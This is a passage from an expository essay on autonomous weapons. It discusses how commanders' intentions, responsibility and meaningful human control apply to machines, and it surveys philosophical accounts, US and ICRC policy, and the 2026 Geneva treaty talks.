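The belief that using machines protects people from blame could do harm even if it is false. The Australian Army Research Centre reports a worry that soldiers who can blame their technology will take less care to prevent mistakes. An officer who expects others to blame the software has less reason to check a target, and she may not learn until her trial that they blame her instead.

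A trial would also differ from these surveys because a court would hear what the officer knew about the weapon's earlier behaviour, whereas the participants read a short story. None of the three papers varied this knowledge or included a question about what the commander had intended. Researchers could easily add a version in which General Smith had read a report that EMEX2 had killed prisoners the month before. If that made little difference to the ratings, it would give reason to fear that the public blames commanders as harshly for bad luck as for carelessness.

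The samples also limit what the results can predict. The participants in the cross-cultural study came from three rich democracies, and people who have lived under drone attacks might judge differently. All the data in the three papers date from before April 2023, when few people had talked much with an AI system. Greater familiarity since then could have made machines seem more like agents, or more like ordinary software.

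### Ordinary usage as evidence about intention

These experiments do not show that machines have intentions. EMEX2 does not exist, and whatever abilities it has, the researchers wrote into the story.

Some philosophers would still give the results more weight. They hold that the word "intention" means what competent speakers use it to mean, and that an intention is not something hidden that scientists might one day find in the brain. Anscombe began from a question that people ordinarily ask one another, and J. L. Austin held in a 1956 lecture on excuses that ordinary language is the first word on such matters, though not the last. If ordinary speakers readily say that a robot knew something, a philosopher who insists that such talk makes no sense has to explain why they understand each other so well.

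This is a good argument against anyone who says that the meaning of "know" or "blame" excludes machines. Sparrow's remark about baulking also looks wrong as a description of most people. But speakers can know what a word means without knowing what it applies to. English speakers can explain what "pregnant" means, but they need a test to find out who is pregnant. Similarly, the participants may have shown that they would call a machine knowing or blameworthy *if* it were as the story describes. Whether any actual weapon is like that depends on how it works, which they could not judge.

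Ordinary usage is also an unreliable guide to intention. In 2003 Joshua Knobe asked people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who starts a profitable programme, knowing it will affect the environment and saying he does not care. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% said he had harmed it intentionally. When it helped, only 23% said he had helped it intentionally, although he was equally indifferent in both cases. Some philosophers conclude that the ordinary idea of acting intentionally is partly moral, and others that disapproval distorts people's judgement. Either way, if people said EMEX2 had killed the soldiers intentionally, they might be expressing horror at the massacre more than describing the machine.

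Ordinary judgements may count for more when the question is responsibility. *Responsibility Gaps*, a survey article, defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading theories allow and how much robust intuitions demand. Experiments are the natural way to find out what those intuitions are and how robust they are. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon trace much of the dispute over gaps to an older dispute about reactive attitudes, which are feelings such as resentment and gratitude towards people for what they do. Philosophers who think that to be responsible is to be a proper object of these attitudes have reason to study when people feel them.

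But the word "proper" is essential there, because people can resent the wrong thing. In 1386 a court in Falaise, Normandy, had a sow hanged for killing a child. The sow was not a murderer, even if the townspeople felt that justice had been done.

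## Proposals to carry the commander's intention into the machine

Some people have looked for ways to keep a weapon's actions close to its commander's intention. Armies already do something similar with human subordinates. An officer who gives an order also states her "commander's intent", meaning the purpose of the operation and the situation she wants at the end of it. Her subordinates may depart from the plan if it stops serving that purpose.

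Suppose a commander orders a lieutenant to destroy the trucks on a certain road so that an enemy artillery battery runs out of shells. If the trucks switch to another road, the lieutenant can move his soldiers there without asking. If the battery surrenders before the trucks arrive, he can let the trucks come and then capture them, since destroying them no longer serves the commander's purpose.

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, explains why armies value giving subordinates a purpose and leaving the method to them. The Prussian field marshal Helmuth von Moltke wrote that no plan is reasonably certain beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. At Goose Green, in the Falklands War, the British instead used a detailed plan in fixed phases, which nearly led to disaster.

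A weapon with a target profile cannot do what the lieutenant does, because a truck matches the profile whether or not the battery has surrendered. To follow the commander's purpose, it would need at least:

- a description of the purpose that is separate from the description of the target;
- a way to find out whether an attack would still serve the purpose;
- some grasp of what the commander would refuse to do for the sake of it;
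- the ability to notice when it knows too little, and then to stop or ask.

Engineers could partly test for the second ability with Ward and colleagues' method. They would run a simulation in which the battery was certain to get no more shells and see whether the weapon still attacked the trucks.

The third is much harder to supply. Blowing up a bridge crowded with refugees might also stop the trucks, but nobody has to tell a lieutenant not to do it. A machine free to choose its own means would need to be given that exception and countless others. A weapon that can attack only trucks is less useful when the plan changes, but it will not attack the bridge. A machine given a purpose can therefore depart further from the commander's intention than one given a narrow target profile, unless it has also been given most of the knowledge she takes for granted.

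Devitt expects orders for machines to be longer and more analytical than orders for human subordinates, who are given room to interpret theirs. A machine's orders would include many more options, with an authorised response to each, so the machine would follow the commander's purpose only as far as the commander had worked it out beforehand.

### Tracking and tracing

Diplomats often say that people must keep "meaningful human control" over weapons, but have struggled to say what it requires. A person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is present and can affect what happens, but hardly controls it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define the term more exactly in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

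Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that a person controls an action if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see that a stranger in the street needs help and still be unable to go out, so the process does not respond to a reason he recognises. Someone manipulated by another person may respond to reasons, but the process is not her own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which people act, and arrive at two conditions for control.

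The first is tracking. The whole system, including its operators and software, must respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would change with the facts. Suppose a tennis fan sees Federer about to beat Nadal in a Wimbledon final and goes to make coffee. While she is away, rain stops play and the BBC shows the previous year's final between the same players. She returns to see Federer serving for the match. Taking this for the live match, she switches off and concludes that he has won. Play later resumes and Federer wins. Her belief is true, but she would have held it even if he had lost, so she does not know that he won.

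A system that tracked whether there were children at a target would detect them if they were there and report none if they were not. Its behaviour must then change as the relevant people's reasons require. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate how tracking can fail with a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It gave the right answers, but by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf.

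Tracking requires only that the weapon's behaviour vary with people's reasons, not that the weapon act for reasons of its own. An army could therefore meet this condition with the machine that Purves and colleagues compared to a sociopath, but doing so would not answer their objection.

The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her to account for it.

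Responsibility may lie with someone who acted much earlier, as the example of airliners shows. Airliners have systems that steer them away from collisions, and pilots normally defer to these systems in a split-second emergency. Pilots therefore have a duty to check beforehand, or have others check, that the aircraft will let them do what they ought to do. Designers have a duty to make that check reasonably easy. If a pilot could not have discovered a fault, responsibility for a resulting crash may lie with the designers.

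### A school bus on the supply road

Suppose the commander sends an autonomous weapon to the road instead of the lieutenant. Its target profile is a vehicle about nine metres long with the heat of a large diesel engine. A school bus on the road matches the profile, so the weapon destroys it.

The weapon failed to track her reasons. She had every reason to spare the children, but the weapon would have behaved the same way whether the vehicle carried children or shells. It responded to the vehicle's length and heat, as the other program responded to snow. If only trucks had used the test road, the weapon could have passed every test without revealing this problem.

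Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept imperfect reliability and say that people may have to set a threshold for how much is enough. The right threshold depends heavily on where the weapon is used. Suppose a weapon spares 99 school buses out of 100. That may be acceptable on a road that a bus uses once a year, but if 40 buses pass every morning, the weapon will attack one about every two and a half days.

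The commander could also change the circumstances instead of the weapon. The paper suggests separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot cope with cyclists, and she could launch at two in the morning, when school buses do not normally run. Her choice of hour would respond to the children's safety, although the weapon itself would not. But this kind of tracking is fragile, because the weapon would still attack a bus bringing children home late from a school trip.

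Whether the attack meets the tracing condition depends on what the people involved understood. Perhaps the engineers knew the weapon could not tell a bus from a truck, but assumed keeping it away from buses was the army's responsibility. The commander may have accepted that she would answer for any deaths, but believed the weapon could recognise buses. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a case like this has a responsibility gap, because no single person understood both the weapon's limits and their own responsibility for it.

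That seems premature, because a failure of tracing may show that several people were at fault rather than nobody. If the manual explained the problem and the commander did not read it, she was still in a position to understand it, which is all their definition requires. If the manual left it out, the engineers may be to blame for not disclosing it, even if they thought that was someone else's job.

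The condition is still useful before a launch, when someone can ask who understands the weapon and find that nobody does. The authors borrow from Saxon a list of what a general would have to consider. It includes:

- the weapon's range, accuracy and explosive power;
- whether it can obey the law in this particular place;
- how much supervision the mission needs;
- whether the staff can switch the weapon off at once;
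- whether the enemy could tamper with its software;
- how well its operators have been trained.

They doubt that a busy commander will manage all this merely because a procedure requires it, and recommend better training.

Now suppose the commander knows the weapon attacks buses but still launches it during the school run, because she badly wants to hit the trucks. Tracing is satisfied. On this account, so is tracking, because the weapon responds to the reasons of the person who uses it, even if those reasons are bad. The account also allows that a system can be under meaningful human control and still do wrong. The two conditions therefore do more to ensure that someone is responsible for the children's deaths than to prevent them.

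### Writing the intention down in advance

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, describes a procedure that might give a commander the understanding that tracing requires. Some machines act too fast for people to follow, some do almost nothing for weeks so that people's attention wanders, and some act in large numbers at once. In all these cases a person would have to decide beforehand. Devitt models her procedure on the advance care directive, a document that patients have used since the 1970s to refuse treatments such as tube feeding in case they later cannot speak for themselves.

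She calls the military version an advance control directive. It would work roughly as follows.

1. **Planning.** The commander works through the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers and experts on decisions and operations. They slow down a fast machine and speed up a slow one until people can follow what it does.
2. **Recording.** The directive describes the machine and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can handle, the missions it may carry out and the legal rules that apply. It also sets out the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what. The remaining entries cover safety procedures, the recovery of damaged machines and the records that the machine must keep.
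3. **Agreement.** The commander in charge of preparing the directive signs it. Devitt suggests that, as a general rule, a higher commander should also understand it and accept ultimate responsibility. In Australia, her case study, the government must separately approve the decision to deploy.
4. **Operation.** While the machine is out of contact, it compares what it senses with the scenarios in the directive and takes only authorised actions.
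5. **Review.** When contact resumes, the machine sends back its records, and the planners use them to prepare the next directive.

A directive applies for a specified period in which people cannot intervene. Devitt does not list an expiry date separately among the directive's contents, though the limits on the mission could include one. Even an expiry date may not be enough. If a ceasefire starts at six, a directive to attack trucks until eight ought to lapse at six, but a weapon out of contact cannot receive the news. The period should therefore be short enough to make such news unlikely, which on most fronts probably means hours rather than weeks.

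The commander's signature also has to reflect an informed and considered decision. Devitt says that a commander who received only part of the relevant information because that suited someone else's agenda did not decide freely enough to be morally responsible. The medical equivalent is a patient who signs a consent form after one short conversation. A commander who has to sign thirty directives in a short time might give each one about as much thought as the Lavender officers gave each name.

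### Events that nobody foresaw

Medical directives have a discouraging record, as Devitt admits. They have had some success, for example with dementia patients, but much evidence suggests that they do not improve the outcomes that matter. Illnesses change quickly, and few conversations about future care cover what actually happens. War is probably no easier to predict. Devitt replies that people can limit a machine to a few functions and may be able to plan adequately for those.

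Suppose the planners anticipate school buses and train the weapon to recognise and spare them. Then a river floods, and the enemy army lends its trucks to a school to evacuate the children. The weapon detects a military truck on the expected road at the expected time and destroys it. An instruction to stop in unfamiliar situations would not have helped, because nothing it detected was unfamiliar.

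A machine can report high confidence and still be wrong. Devitt imagines a ground robot that reports with 95% confidence that it has found an enemy truck. The figure means only that the image fits what the software learned, and the enemy may have put out cardboard wheels to fool the robot. In fog, the robot might mistake every vehicle for a truck. Devitt compares the problem of getting a machine to recognise when its judgement is unreliable to an old problem in cognitive science that may have no solution.

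When a patient's directive does not fit her illness, a relative or doctor can consider what she would have wanted, as the lieutenant does for his commander. A badly worded medical directive is tolerable because someone can interpret it this way, but a weapon out of contact has nobody to interpret its directive.

A patient also decides about her own body, while a commander decides about other people's. Devitt considers the objection that commanders risk nothing by signing, and answers that they risk legal responsibility and moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something wrong. Those risks may make a commander careful, but the children in the truck still haven't agreed to anything, so the commander's signature can show who is responsible for the attack but can't make it permissible.

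Advance directives therefore suit missions where surprises do little harm. Devitt's less controversial examples are robots that search tunnels for trapped miners, torpedoes that disable a ship, and automatic defences against cyberattacks. She argues only that anyone who believes a particular use of an autonomous weapon is justified should have to write down why, and does not claim that directives make every such weapon acceptable.

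### A past intention and a present decision

A commander who authorizes a strike on Monday is hardly less responsible if the weapon kills on Tuesday, even though it may seem that nobody decided to kill anyone on Tuesday. Devitt points out that someone who plants a garden feels responsible for the harvest six months later, and a man who mails a bomb cannot excuse himself by saying he was asleep when it went off.

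The commander loses the chance to change her mind. Bratman held that intentions resist reconsideration, but a person can still reconsider a plan when something important changes, as when she calls off a picnic because it starts to rain. A signed directive does not adjust to a change in circumstances unless the commander foresaw it or can still communicate with the weapon.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives an example of how soon this can matter. Aerial reconnaissance spots a formation of enemy tanks, and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones to attack it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for them one by one.

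The answer depends on why the commander wanted to attack. If she wanted to stop the formation from advancing, its scattering may already have achieved that. If she wanted to destroy the tanks, they are still targets. A good directive could record her purpose. But if some of the tanks had stopped between houses, she might want to see the street before deciding, and a directive written earlier could not contain the judgment she would have made then.

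Critics such as Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell, whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss, therefore say that a person must decide on each individual attack shortly before it begins. Roorda thinks it is enough for commanders to follow NATO's targeting procedures before the launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control does not require someone to be close to the attack in time or space, but they do not think existing procedures are enough.

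As with the approvals in Gaza, a late decision helps only if the operator has new information. An operator who gets a clear picture of the bus can save the children, but one who sees only a dot labeled "truck" probably cannot.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American policy, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions, or else stop or get further instructions. This resembles a minimal version of commander's intent, in which the weapon must stay within the commander's limits but need not understand the reasons for them.

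The directive does not require her to choose each target. It distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which may attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. According to Just Security, "any armored vehicle" would probably be too broad to count as such a group, but the Pentagon has not said how narrow a group must be. If the scattered tanks still count as one group, a person has chosen the drones' targets and the drones are still semi-autonomous; otherwise, the drones became autonomous in mid-flight.

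Officials left the word "appropriate" open on purpose. According to Just Security, the American mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the right amount of judgement depends on the circumstances. A ship's crew under missile attack may have seconds to respond, while someone attacking a road can usually wait. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the ambiguous phrase from its 2012 policy. A flexible standard is sensible guidance for people who design very different weapons, but it does little to restrain an army that decides for itself what is appropriate.

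The directive's wording may already have changed. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive and called for yearly reviews after that. The White House wanted AI systems to respect the chain of command. The memorandum, which Nguyen and Horowitz discuss in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, makes the military chain of command, not outside regulators, accountable for AI.

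NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting guidance that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without announcing it. The new text foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas at present a person initiates them. It says the speed of future wars and progress by America's adversaries may require completely autonomous systems, and warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, which may be true today, but the passage on AI-initiated actions describes future systems.

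### Bans and limits

The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict and those that target human beings, and to restrict the rest. In 2021 it suggested that the permitted weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, operate within limits on duration, area and scale, and be used only where there are no civilians. It also asked for human supervision and the ability to switch a weapon off in time.

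Under the ban on targeting people, armies could still kill soldiers, but a person would have to select them. The ICRC would therefore require a particular intention when the target is a human being, and accept a general one when it is a radar or a warship. This does not fully protect people, because vehicles have people inside them. The weapon on the supply road was targeting trucks, but it misclassified a bus as one and killed the children on board.

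The other limits would protect the bus better. No commander could send the weapon to a road that civilians use, so it would never have to tell a bus from a truck. Such limits keep the machine away from places where somebody would have to interpret the commander's purpose, but they don't teach it anything about that purpose.

The main rules and proposals differ in what they ask a person to decide.

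| Rule or proposal | What a person must settle | Must a person choose each target? |
|---|---|---|
| Asaro and O'Connell | Each attack, shortly before it starts | Yes |
| US directive, semi-autonomous weapons | A target or a specific group of targets | Yes, at least as part of a group |
| US directive, autonomous weapons | Time, area and other limits | No |
| ICRC, attacks on people | Whom to attack | Yes |
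| ICRC, attacks on objects | Type of target, area, duration and scale | No |
| Devitt's advance directive | Authorised missions and their limits | Not necessarily |

The phrase "each attack" can hide this difference. If an attack begins with the launch, as the ICRC holds, a decision about one attack may lead to twenty explosions. A rule requiring human judgement about every attack might then require only a careful launch. Critics such as Asaro want someone to decide about each target, which is much more demanding.

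### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2023 the Convention's group of governmental experts agreed that states should, where necessary, limit the types of target an autonomous weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. These limits do not require anyone to intend each strike.

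In September 2026 the group reached consensus on what its report calls "elements for an instrument", but according to A News it did not settle the instrument's legal status. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, urged states to base a new protocol on these elements and negotiate it within a year.

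The Review Conference held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November did not agree to this. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed treaty negotiations. Some delegations objected to "negotiate", and according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference settled on "develop". The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

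The United Nations disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and pointed out, in a statement that A News quotes, that 163 states had supported negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before.

Supporters of a treaty want rules before armies come to depend on these weapons. They worry about unlawful killings, biased software and deaths for which nobody is held responsible. The UN human rights office also said that, without a ban, weapons that target people could spread to armed groups and criminals. This danger seems real, because software is easy to copy and the Zaporizhzhia drones ran on cheap civilian hardware. But a treaty would bind states, not criminals, who would get around it if the parts stayed on sale.

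The United States and Russia opposed a binding text, and both have argued in earlier talks that the existing law of war is enough. That law already forbids attacking a school bus, but it does not specify how large an area a commander may leave to a machine or for how long. Two commanders who promise to obey it could launch the same weapon, one for ten minutes and the other for ten days.

The American argument about speed is more convincing for some weapons than for others. A ship may have to shoot down a missile faster than any officer can react, but the ICRC's proposals would allow that, because a missile is an object. The proposed ban on targeting people would disadvantage armies more, because when the enemy jams radio links, a drone that finds soldiers by itself can still attack, while a piloted one may be lost. Ukraine has as much reason as any country to want such drones, yet the Ukrainian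 news site LB.ua, citing The Guardian, lists it among the states that supported a treaty or were open to one.

The Convention works by consensus, so a few states can block a treaty that most want. The others could negotiate one elsewhere, as states did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. The United States and Russia never joined that ban. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it, because they feared a Russian attack and wanted mines to defend their borders.
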